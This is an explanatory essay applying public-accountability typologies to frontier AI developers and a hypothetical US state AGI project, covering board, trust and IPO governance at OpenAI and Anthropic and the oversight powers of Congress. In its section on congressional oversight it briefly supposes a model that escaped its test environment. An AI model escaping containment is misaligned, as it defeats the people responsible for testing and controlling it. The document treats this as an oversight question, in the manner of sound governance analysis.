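# Typologies of public accountability applied to AI developers

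## What is public accountability, and what kinds are there?

Public accountability is the obligation of those with power over public affairs to explain how they use it to somebody who can question them, judge their answers and impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens traces the word back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's landholders to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. The relationship has since reversed, and citizens now expect to call their rulers to account through parliaments, courts, auditors and many other bodies.

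Developers of advanced AI now face much the same expectation. People disagree, especially in the United States, about whether a government or private companies should build the most powerful systems, and part of that disagreement is about which of the two anyone could hold to account.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program falls far short of it, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line and how to tell whether a system has crossed it.

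A state AGI project is a government-owned or government-directed effort to build AGI, regardless of who employs the staff. A ministry might hire the researchers itself, or pay a company to do the work while its own officials decide what to build and when to use it.

A private lab is a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, under its own management. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A company can take government contracts and follow many regulations and still be a private lab, as long as its own managers make the decisions. The boundary is blurry because a contract can have so many conditions that officials are in effect directing the work.

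### A narrow definition

"Accountable" is mostly a word of praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, cites the political scientist Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, between 50 and 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, among them a Polluter Accountability Act and an Accountability for Presidential Gifts Act, and most of them hardly used the word again. Used as praise, "accountable" simply means open, fair and responsible. Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which one party can make another answer to it. He finds the virtue sense more often in American debate and the mechanism sense more often in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholarship.

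People disagree about what accountability consists of as a virtue, so they can argue indefinitely about whether a given company or ministry has it. Whether an accountability mechanism exists is closer to a question of fact, such as whether a court has jurisdiction or a committee can compel a witness.

Bovens's 2007 definition covers accountability only as a mechanism, a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a single superior or a journalist. Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements, and a relationship must have all of them to count as accountability.

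1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum. An explanation that the actor scatters at random does not count; it has to go to somebody in particular.
2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. A statute may impose it, but it can also be informal, as with press conferences, or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. This is the loosest of the seven elements, since an actor who has imposed a duty on itself can usually lift it again.
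3. The actor must explain and justify. It supplies information about tasks, results or procedures, and after a failure it gives reasons. Propaganda does not qualify.
4. The account concerns the actor's conduct. That might be its spending or its fairness to applicants or, for politicians in the English-speaking countries, their sexual behaviour.
5. The forum can pose questions, and can dispute both the information and the legitimacy of the conduct.
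6. The forum can pass judgement. It approves the annual accounts, denounces the policy, condemns the official.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption, who had to answer the accusations in both a Belgian criminal court and the EU's Court of Justice. Even without a sentence, the publicity alone ruined her public image and career.

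Scholars dispute the seventh element, the possibility of consequences. Some would stop at judgement, or even at reporting and debate. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from providing information voluntarily. For example, a company might brief a legislative committee about a safety test that went badly. If the committee can do nothing with the information, the company decides how much to tell and loses nothing by stopping. If the committee can block a contract or send the file to a prosecutor, the company takes a risk by answering evasively. On Bovens's view, only the second briefing is a case of accountability, even if the company says the same thing in both. The consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold others to account.

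He deliberately chose "consequences" over the more usual "sanctions". An ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints, often cannot punish anyone but still gets wrongs put right. Forums can reward as well as punish. The consequences may also come from somebody other than the forum. For example, an audit office may expose waste, after which parliament presses the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

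### Transparency, consultation and control

Three things regularly pass for accountability and fall short of it.

A developer that publishes two hundred pages on the risks of its newest system is being transparent, and a forum could make good use of those pages. But readers have no right to ask why a test is missing, and they can do nothing if the developer declines to answer. Publication can become accountability when an audience starts to use it. Bovens describes school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents responded by complaining or moving their children, but the heads of the schools increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public.

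For Bovens, accountability concerns what an actor has already done, so consulting people before a decision does not count. A ministry that invites comments on a draft rule is collecting advice. Those who comment may improve the rule, but they gain no power to judge the ministry afterwards. Bovens is criticising the European Commission, whose papers on governance had offered wider participation as a way to more accountability. He admits that the distinction is not always sharp. Danish ministers have to explain their positions to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels, and may have to change them. Officials everywhere also adjust their plans because they expect to face questions later. For a technology whose failures might be hard to reverse, most of the value of retrospective accountability comes from this effect on earlier decisions.

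Control is a broader concept than accountability. A government that attaches conditions to a grant, or an executive who gives a direct order, steers what other people do without anyone having to explain anything. The distinction matters for a state AGI project because a government that owns the project controls it, more or less by definition, but the officials who exercise that control may or may not have to answer to a forum of their own.

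### Four questions about any arrangement

Once a relationship passes the test, Bovens classifies it by whom the actor answers to, who the actor is, what the actor answers for, and why.

To whom? He names five kinds of forum and says that there may be more.

Political accountability follows a chain of delegation. Voters give power to representatives, who in a parliamentary system pass most of it to ministers, who pass much of it to civil servants and agencies. Each group answers to the one that gave it power, and voters pass judgement at elections. Parties and the media act as informal political forums. Legal accountability means answering to courts. Bovens thinks it the least ambiguous kind, because judges work from detailed standards in statutes and precedents. Administrative accountability means answering to independent bodies outside the organisation that are not courts, such as audit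 offices, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory authorities. Professional accountability means answering to peers. Doctors and engineers, for example, belong to professions with codes of practice and disciplinary tribunals that can summon members. Social accountability means answering to customers, interest groups and the public at large. Bovens leaves open how far these social relationships count as accountability, since the public often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences, and it is often unclear who the forum would be.

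An organisation usually faces several of these forums at once, each with different concerns. An auditor asks about money, a court about legality, and a newspaper about what is newsworthy. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. It can lead to overload, which *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) describes as a state in which giving account takes up extraordinary amounts of time, the criteria contradict each other, the standards exceed what any comparable body achieves, and people are tempted to meet the measures and neglect the task. A large number of forums around a developer is therefore not in itself a good sign.

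From outside a large organisation, it can be very hard to tell who is accountable for what it does. Many people contribute to a decision, and they inherit rules they did not write and leave before their own take effect. The organisation's conduct is then the product of what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". This is the problem of many hands, and forums have four ways of coping with it.

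- Under corporate accountability the forum treats the organisation as a single actor and leaves aside who did what.
- Under hierarchical accountability the person at the top answers for everybody, and then calls subordinates to account inside.
- Under collective accountability the forum may pick any member to answer for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to square with modern ideas of guilt, except in small bodies such as a cabinet.
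- Under individual accountability each person answers for their own part, as a physician does before a medical tribunal.

Individual accountability is the fairest kind because it depends on what each person did. When officials of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, kept secret accounts, it mattered whether a person had ordered them, condoned them or had only processed data in the same building. But the forum must find out who did what, which is hard when many hands are involved. Corporate accountability avoids this problem, but it is not equally available against private and public developers. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept the liability of corporate bodies, sometimes even under criminal law, while most European countries exempt public bodies from criminal liability. In 2007 he could name only Norway, Denmark and Ireland as accepting criminal liability for both central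 and local government.

Accountability can be classified by what the account is about. It may be financial (whether money was properly spent), procedural (whether the organisation followed the right steps) or about the product (what the outcome was). A forum with full authority over one of these may have none over another. An audit office could check every invoice for a data centre but have no authority to ask whether the system trained there was safe to release. An accountability gap, which Bovens calls a deficit, exists when no forum can obtain an account of a consequential decision, judge it and bring about consequences.

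An actor's obligation to account to a forum can be vertical, horizontal or diagonal, depending on why the actor answers. It is vertical where the forum has formal power over the actor, as a minister has over an agency or a court has under the law. It is horizontal where the forum has no such power and the actor accounts for itself out of a sense of moral duty, as is usually the case in social accountability. Most auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen have a diagonal relationship with the organisations they oversee. They cannot give orders and have few means of forcing compliance, but they report to a minister or parliament that has those powers. Bovens calls this accountability "in the shadow of hierarchy". The strength of a diagonal forum therefore depends largely on how willing the minister or parliament is to act.

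The four classifications are independent, so a single relationship gets a label from each. For example, the president of the European Commission is accountable to the European Parliament. This accountability is political by its forum, and hierarchical by its actor because the president speaks for the whole Commission. It is financial or procedural when it concerns the Commission's handling of money, and vertical because Parliament can force the Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote.

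### Romzek and Dubnick's table

Twenty years earlier, Romzek and Dubnick (1987) had classified accountability differently in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, where they were trying to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argued that a public agency faces many expectations and uses different systems of accountability to manage them. The systems differ in whether the source of control is inside or outside the agency, and in how much control that source has over what the agency does. Imperial's university lecture notes, *Accountability*, give the relationship behind each of the four combinations, following the version that Romzek and Dubnick published in 1994.

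| | Control from inside the agency | Control from outside the agency |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of control | Bureaucratic: a superior supervises a subordinate through orders and standard procedures | Legal: an outsider holds the agency to a law, a mandate or a contract |
| Low degree of control | Professional: managers who are not experts defer to employees who are | Political: the agency responds to constituents, such as elected officials or the public |

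They consider all four kinds legitimate ways to run an agency, but think an agency can still rely on the wrong one. They contend that the pursuit of political and bureaucratic accountability distracted NASA from the professional standards that had been its strength. This is an interpretation of a single case, but it raises the possibility that putting AI developers under more supervisors could distract them from professional standards too.

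The two typologies agree on the main point, that an organisation is accountable in several directions at once and that the demands conflict. They also share much of their vocabulary, but three of the shared words mean different things in each.

For Bovens, legal accountability means accountability to courts. Romzek and Dubnick use the term for accountability to any outsider who can impose formal sanctions or enforce a contract, including a regulator that can issue fines or a government department that enforces the terms of a purchase. Bovens would call the regulator an administrative forum. Professional accountability, for Bovens, means that peers, often in an association outside the organisation, can judge a colleague. For Romzek and Dubnick, it means that a manager trusts the organisation's experts and gives them discretion. A lab that lets its senior researchers decide on safety has professional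 accountability in Romzek and Dubnick's sense, but it may have none in Bovens's sense if no body of peers can ask those researchers to justify their decisions.

The two typologies differ most on political accountability. In the table, it is one of the weak forms and is essentially responsiveness to constituents. Bovens does not count responsiveness as accountability, and he classes most political forums as vertical ones with formal power. He would class some of what Romzek and Dubnick call political accountability, such as attention to public opinion, as social accountability or leave it out.

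Despite their similar names, Romzek and Dubnick's "bureaucratic" accountability means answering to one's own superiors, whereas Bovens's "administrative" accountability means answering to independent outsiders. Bovens has no separate forum type for superiors. His types are more useful for comparing a state project with a company because they identify who holds the developer to account. But the comparison also needs Romzek and Dubnick's bureaucratic type, since much of what happens in any large developer happens between managers and staff.

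### Lindberg's third dimension

Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, counts well over a hundred subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature and criticizes this proliferation. He is especially critical of Bovens and the "Utrecht School", arguing that their terms "actor" and "forum" rename old ideas and blur the difference between accountability and other limits on power. His own core definition has five conditions: an agent; an area in which the agent has responsibility; a principal to whom the agent owes an account; the principal's right to demand information and reasons; and the principal's right to sanction an agent who fails to give them.

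His complaint about the vocabulary is only partly persuasive. "Principal" suggests somebody who has delegated a task, which fits Lindberg's description of accountability as starting with a transfer of decision-making power. But courts and medical tribunals transfer no power to the people they judge, so "forum" fits them better.

Lindberg and Bovens disagree about sanctions. Lindberg requires only that the principal have a right to punish a failure to give an account. Some principals can also punish the decision itself, but his definition does not require this. An ombudsman, for instance, typically cannot penalise an office for a bad decision but can go to court if the office withholds information about it. By that standard, a committee that could compel testimony about an AI system would be exercising accountability even if it could do nothing about the system. Bovens's definition requires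 that the developer could face consequences after an unfavourable judgement, though he would accept bad publicity as one. Lindberg also explicitly requires a standard of acceptable conduct against which the principal can measure the account. This requirement is hard to meet for a new technology.

His typology keeps Romzek and Dubnick's two dimensions and adds the direction in which the relationship runs, which gives twelve types.

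| Source and strength of control | Upward | Downward | Among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, strong | Business | Bureaucratic | Audit |
| Inside, weak | Client to patron | Patron to client | Peer or professional |
| Outside, strong | Representative | Fiscal | Legal |
| Outside, weak | Societal | Political | Reputational |

Accountability runs upward when the forum normally ranks below the actor it holds to account, as voters do with a government and shareholders do with executives. The 1987 table would put shareholders and line managers in the same cell, since both exercise strong control from within, but Lindberg separates them by direction. He says legal accountability mostly runs downward, as when courts judge citizens, businesses and politicians, but runs between equals when a constitutional court reviews another branch of the state. A court would therefore hold a private lab to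 account downward, but may be dealing with an equal when it judges a project that belongs to the executive.

Lindberg uses "political" accountability only for politicians' supervision of the bureaucracy. He thinks it is weak because politicians are few and busy, while officials handle thousands of matters a day. He calls voters' hold over politicians "representative" accountability. He uses "horizontal" to mean between equals, whereas Bovens uses it mainly to mean voluntary.

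Lindberg warns that findings about one type of accountability do not carry over to another. Reformers like to model public services on the relationship between a company and its shareholders. But shareholders have a single aim, profit, and real power to demand information, while the users of a service want many things and have little power. Evidence that shareholders discipline managers is therefore not evidence that customers or voters would.

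### Three standards for judging an arrangement

Identifying which forums exist is descriptive, but evaluating them requires a view of what accountability is for. Bovens finds three such views in the literature, each with its own test for a good forum.

One purpose of accountability is democratic control. Power belongs to the citizens, who delegate it through a chain of representatives and officials, and accountability lets them see how it is used. An arrangement does well if elected bodies learn what the executive is doing and can make it change course to suit their preferences. A second purpose, from the liberal tradition of Locke and Montesquieu, is to prevent abuse of power. Here it matters less whose preferences prevail than whether anybody can stop a ruler who oversteps. This requires a forum with the powers and capacity to investigate, a reason to use them, and sanctions strong enough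 to deter. A third purpose is learning. An arrangement does well if it gives the organisation accurate, timely feedback and moves it to do better. The forum has to be strong enough for people to take it seriously, and safe enough that they do not spend their energy defending themselves.

The last condition suggests that these standards can conflict, because a forum that terrifies wrongdoers will hear few frank admissions of error. They can conflict in other ways too. For example, judges who strike down a law protect citizens against abuse of power but also overrule the people's elected representatives, and strict rules against corruption can make an agency's staff afraid to try anything new.

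In 2008, Bovens and two co-authors tested the standards on the boards that oversee Dutch government agencies working at arm's length from their ministries. They studied eight boards and interviewed about forty people. On paper, the boards could meet all the standards. The minister appoints their members, who represent the minister. Major financial decisions need the boards' approval, and the boards may demand access to the agency's buildings and records. Their members also have long experience.

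The boards met about once every two months and acted as sparring partners for management, which brought them its plans while there was still time to change them and took their advice seriously. Bovens and colleagues assess the boards consistently positively on learning, but almost entirely negatively on preventing abuse of power, because they seldom used their investigative powers and paid little attention to impropriety. In 2004, the director of UWV, the social security agency, had to leave after a public row over spending on its new head office. The board had approved the general guidelines for the move but failed to monitor how management followed them. The boards did no better on democratic control. They gave the minister a little more information, but tended to take the agency's side when the two clashed, and one member told the interviewers, "I'm not here to help the minister."

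The two negative findings seem well supported, since a scandal that nobody caught and a board that backs the other party are hard to dismiss. The positive finding is weaker because it rests mostly on the word of board members and managers who got on well with each other, and the researchers acknowledge that the boards' influence on decisions is difficult to trace. Nobody measured whether the agencies performed better as a result.

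Bovens and colleagues do not combine the three results into one verdict, because the verdict would depend on how much weight the assessor gives each standard, which is a matter of political conviction. The same will hold for AI developers. Someone who mainly fears that a government would turn AGI against its own citizens will look for forums that can investigate and punish, while someone who mainly fears an accident may prefer a forum to which engineers will readily admit mistakes. The two could reasonably choose different arrangements on the same facts.

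## Does a framework made for government agencies fit an AI company?

The typologies come from the study of government and rest on the assumption that citizens have delegated power to the actor. A parliament can make a minister explain a decision because voters gave the minister the power to make it. A private lab's managers get their authority from shareholders, and the company may train and sell whatever the law does not forbid. Bovens (2005) presented an earlier version of his scheme in *Public Accountability*, which covers only officials who spend public money, exercise public authority or run bodies under public law, and leaves out managers of purely private organisations.

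Even so, his definition of accountability applies fairly easily to companies, since a company can owe a forum an explanation under a statute, a contract or its own promise. Lindberg's definition is harder to apply, because a company's principals are its shareholders, not the public.

Bovens uses "public" in two senses, that the account is open to citizens and that the actor belongs to the public sector. When a company's directors question its chief executive in a closed meeting, they hold that person to account, but the accountability is not public in either sense.

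### What companies and departments answer for

Richard Mulgan, a political scientist at the Australian National University, concluded in *Comparing Accountability in the Public and Private Sectors* (2000) that companies are more accountable for their "bottom line", while public bodies generally face stricter requirements, especially about process and general policy. In *The accountability of Community Sector Agencies*, Mulgan (2001) set out who receives which account, using an Australian government department under a minister and a large listed company as typical cases.

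| What the account is about | Who hears it from a department | Who hears it from a company |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law and reporting finances | Courts, the auditor-general | Courts, the companies regulator, the competition regulator |
| General policy and performance | Parliament, the auditor-general, users of freedom-of-information law | Shareholders |
| Treatment of a particular person | Internal review, ombudsman, tribunals, courts | Internal complaints staff, industry ombudsmen, courts |

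The public and private sectors differ most over general policy. A customer can complain about a faulty product, and may win compensation, but has no right to ask why the company chose to make it. Mulgan uses economists' terms to say that customers have "exit", since they can buy elsewhere, but no "voice" in such decisions.

He also explains the difference. Profit is a fairly clear goal, so owners can judge managers by results and leave them free to choose their methods. The public interest is contested, but people who cannot agree on whether a policy turned out well may still agree on whether officials reached it fairly, so governments have to account for their procedures in much more detail.

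Mulgan was not writing about AI, but his reasoning also applies to AI companies, some of which have adopted goals as contestable as any government's. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Quarterly accounts don't show whether a company is doing that. If contestable goals call for procedural accountability, such a company should owe more of it than an ordinary manufacturer, even though company law treats them much alike.

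Goodin's *Democratic Accountability* distinguishes three accountability regimes, in which governments answer mainly for their actions, businesses for their results, and non-profits for their intentions. He thinks the regimes can support each other but can also undercut each other when people ignore the differences. An AI company with a humanitarian charter and outside investors is subject to at least two of them.

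Companies do not simply answer for less than government agencies do. An article in Governing, a magazine for American state and local officials, contrasts the "extensive" accountability of government, which answers to many parties, with the "intensive" accountability of a company, which answers to a few that watch it closely. Owners who stand to lose money will probably notice a wasted data centre sooner than a legislature would.

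### Should a company that affects everyone answer like a public body?

Citizens may call a government to account both because they delegated power to it and because they have to live with what it does. On the second view, a company whose decisions affect everyone should answer to everyone, whoever gave it its power. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that developers of large language models should not make decisions about training, deployment and use alone, because those decisions have such wide effects.

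The argument is strongest for people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Mulgan's customer without a voice can at least stop buying from the company. Someone whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack carried out with an AI system may never have bought anything from the system's developer, so they do not have that option.

The market can hold an AI developer accountable when customers act as the forum and punish a bad developer by refusing to deal with it. This may work well for a chatbot that gives poor legal advice, but it works badly for harms that fall on strangers and for systems that the developer never sells. Some people think the market provides enough accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes the position of Hoffman and Beato, who want "permissionless innovation", in which developers need no approval before they release a system.

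Mulgan makes a different objection. People often claim that companies answer to a wide circle of "stakeholders", but Mulgan finds that this usually stops short of any duty to release information or accept directions. Unless a statute requires them to answer to stakeholders, most companies will do so only when it suits their business. This is an objection to relying on goodwill, so anyone who wants companies to answer more widely could accept it and ask for a statute.

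Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, points out that carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, big banks and drugmakers must all follow binding safety rules, whereas governments have let AI companies write their own. The comparison is a good argument for rules about testing and safety. But a drugmaker answers to a regulator for whether its drug is safe, and does not have to justify to a parliament which diseases it chose to study. Even strictly regulated industries answer to the public far more for their products and procedures than for their general direction.

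The case for holding AI companies to more than product regulation assumes that controlling AGI would be more like governing than like selling medicine. People who expect AGI to be a powerful product can be content with product regulation, but those who expect it to give its owner power comparable to a state's will want the owner to be accountable much as a state is. Much of the disagreement about private labs depends on this prediction, which accountability theory cannot settle.

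### The owners

Owner accountability means answering to shareholders, investors and a company's board. Bovens leaves it out of his forums because his actors have no owners of this kind, but Lindberg's table includes it as "business" accountability. It meets every part of the narrow definition because shareholders elect directors, who can demand documents from the chief executive, reject the explanation and dismiss the executive. Mulgan adds that the share price gives shareholders a continuous measure of managers' performance.

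The demands outside investors can make depend on what they negotiated. A large investor may have obtained a board seat or regular reports, while a small one can usually do little except vote or sell its shares.

Some AI companies have modified this arrangement by becoming public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Delaware law, under which OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. The company must report to its shareholders on the purpose at least every two years. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance, so the people affected cannot enforce the directors' duty to consider them. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form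 permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders.

#### OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 its non-profit board still controlled the profit-making company that built its products. The directors were bound to serve a mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

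OpenAI's board was formally a strong forum. The directors could ask questions, judge the answers and impose the heaviest penalty available to a board. The penalty failed because the staff and the main investor could have moved most of OpenAI's value to another company. Many employees also held stakes in OpenAI that the crisis put at risk.

Some people conclude from the board's defeat that a board appointed to protect a mission cannot win against the people who supply the money and the labour. Others think this board lost because it never explained its reasons in any detail, so employees had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A law firm hired by the reconstituted board later found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, which is consistent with both explanations.

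In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had examined the plan. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns, which is a stricter duty than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have. This duty was weaker in practice than it might have been, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors at the time also sat on the company's board and so were largely overseeing themselves.

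#### Anthropic's Trust and its share listing

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds one special share, and according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), that share elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it.

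These arrangements came to matter to more people on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anyone can now own part of the company, but public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. Two large investors, Google and Amazon, have even less say because they receive shares without voting rights. The AI commentator Zvi notes this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the registration statement that American companies must file before selling shares.

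Owner accountability normally works because the people who vote are different from the people who manage. At Anthropic they overlap, since the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, are among the seven founders who control a majority of the votes. Other shareholders can still question them but cannot outvote them on most matters.

That leaves the Trust, which can remove directors, as the main forum independent of management. Zvi doubts that this power is decisive because, on his reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The Trust also looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The founders' control could lapse, however. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a rule that starts a 450-day transition if fewer than three founders remain in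 the group for 90 consecutive days. Their special share disappears at the end of that transition, and the Trust would then matter much more. It is hard to say who the trustees answer to, since Anthropic's original design had them choose their own successors.

The listing did give the public its first long, legally required account of the company's risks. International Business Times counts about 94 pages of risk factors. They include a warning that an AI catastrophe could cause damage too large to insure, and Kornbluh quotes another, that Anthropic "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". These warnings might lead a regulator to ask further questions. Investors could read the same pages, and the shares, which Anthropic had priced at $83, opened at $111.50.

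Shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, however large the disaster, and a bankrupt company cannot compensate everyone it has harmed. Shareholders may therefore reasonably accept a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse.

Owners ask about growth, margins, debts, whether executives are telling them the truth, and any danger that might cost the company money. They have much less reason to ask about harm that the company will never have to pay for. A benefit charter or a trust can put people on the board who want to ask about that harm, but it cannot guarantee them the votes or allies to act on the answers.

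### Five decisions to account for

Five of a developer's decisions are important enough that a forum might want an account of them. Bovens's division of accountability into financial, procedural and product types shows roughly what that account would contain, although most of the decisions involve more than one type.

| Decision | Main kind of account | What a forum would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Financial | Who approved the spending, and was it justified? |
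| Using a model internally | Procedural | Who had access, for what work, and after which tests? |
| Releasing a model | Product | What has it done to users and to other people? |
| Handling an incident | Procedural | How soon did the developer notice, contain and report it? |
| Granting or refusing a government's use | Product | What did the government do with the model, or without it? |

Training a frontier model requires enormous computing power, and owners watch the spending closely. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to roughly $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and almost all of that money will go on computing and infrastructure. Shareholders can ask whether revenue will cover that sum, but they are less likely to ask whether a particular system should exist. Anderljung and colleagues want outside scrutiny to inform even the decision whether to train a model.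 A complete financial account of a training run could still omit that decision, which is the most important question about it.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most capable models will be used this way before anyone outside sees them, for example to write code or to speed up research on the next model. Customers cannot punish a developer for a model that it does not sell. Stix and colleagues found that there appeared to be no rules for internal use. In most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts they examined from the United States and the European Union, the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use, depending on how courts and regulators interpret it. They add that much the same concerns would remain if a government took over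 the companies, so a state AGI project would need to address them too.

The existing forums handle release decisions best, because buyers, critics and competitors can test a released model. But most of them can judge only what they notice, and a model's effects on people who never use it may take a long time to appear.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report both actual harms and near misses to governments, other participating developers and independent experts. Reporting alone does not amount to accountability, but Kolt and colleagues also want any government body that receives the reports to have the technical competence to understand them, the legal authority to respond and enough independence to do so impartially.

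A government's use of a model is the hardest of the five to place. Suppose an intelligence agency asks a company for a system that can search millions of private messages. If the company agrees, its owners will ask about the revenue and the agency will ask whether the system works, but the people whose messages it searches will have no part in either discussion. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report the uses of their models only to government, which is sensible for most uses but helps little when the government is the user. In a state AGI project, there might be no separate decision about use to examine, because the officials who direct the work could be the same people who want to use it.

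### How scholars have applied the typologies to AI

Most academic work that applies accountability theory to AI concerns organisations that use algorithms, especially public agencies. Companies that build the systems tend to appear as suppliers. This focus is understandable, since the theory came from public administration and the scandals that prompted much of the work involved welfare offices, police forces and courts.

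*What to Account for When Accounting for Algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) gathered 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018 and organised the 93 most relevant by the parts of Bovens's definition. It showed that the framework could bring order to a literature scattered across law, computer science and the social sciences. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2021) examined public agencies that rely on algorithms for policing, bail or sentencing. It found difficulties at each stage of accountability, beginning with officials who cannot explain a recommendation because the system is opaque or its vendor keeps it secret. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) covered AI more generally. It defined accountability as answerability and listed seven features that any accountability arrangement has to specify, including the agent, the forum and the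 standards.

The study from this period most relevant to developers is also about public agencies. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) analysed 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector. They describe a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software she does not understand. She can give honest reasons for relying on it, but they are poor ones because nobody trained her to see its limits. Loi and Spielkamp argue that answerability is only formal if the public can demand an explanation from the agency but not from the company that designed the software. This could happen on a larger scale when many agencies depend on one frontier model.

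Work from 2025 and 2026 is more varied. *Accountability Capture* (2025) uses Bovens's concepts of actor and forum to study record-keeping, and holds that any log or file can be useful for accountability if it helps somebody give an account to a forum. *Can AI be Accountable?* considers whether a forum could request information from an AI system, discuss it with the system and impose a sanction. This would require enforced governing structures around the system. It is unclear whom a sanction would hurt, since the company would pay the fine or lose the contract.

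Research on frontier AI developers has begun to use the same ideas. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), on control over the pace of frontier AI, cites Bovens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the documents that set out how developers will manage severe risks. These frameworks can help a company learn, or they can give outsiders commitments to check its conduct against. The published ones appear to serve learning and experiment more than accountability, and developers remain free to rewrite them. Legislators have started to limit that freedom. California's SB-53, for example, makes developers liable for violating the commitments in their published frameworks.

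## What could elected politicians do about each kind of project?

Elected politicians would run a state AGI project on the voters' behalf, but they don't run private labs, so they would formally have far more power over the state project. How much of that power they could use would depend on what they knew about the project, and governments have kept some of their most dangerous projects secret from nearly all elected politicians.

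### From the voters to the project director

Suppose the US government built AGI inside the Department of Energy, which already owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. Voters elect a president, who appoints an energy secretary, who puts a director in charge of the project. Each is accountable to whoever chose them. The secretary can ask the director about anything, from a missed deadline to a model that escaped its test environment, and can replace the director if the answers are poor. The president can do the same with the secretary. Voters have much less control over the president, because they vote only once every four years on everything the president has done, and a second-term president cannot run again. Someone who dislikes the project may still vote for the president because of tax policy.

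American voters also elect Congress, which gives them a second way to hold the project accountable. Department officials must ask Congress for money every year and defend the request before committees, whose members can cut it, attach conditions or forbid a particular use. The Senate can question and reject a nominee for secretary, but it would vote on the director only if a statute required it. Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Congress can dismiss the secretary or the director only by impeachment, which takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

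Congress can act most directly through funding. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a programme to search private records for signs of terrorism. Congress restricted the programme's funding the next year and then cut it off, closing the office that ran it. Journalists later reported that parts of the research had continued at intelligence agencies, under budgets the public could not see.

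A determined president can get around these powers. When Congress declined in 2019 to approve the sum Donald Trump wanted for a border wall, he declared a national emergency and redirected $3.6 billion of military construction money. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution. Subpoenas are also hard to enforce against the executive branch, because its own Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy them. In 2012 the House held the attorney general, Eric Holder, in contempt for withholding documents, but his department declined to prosecute him.

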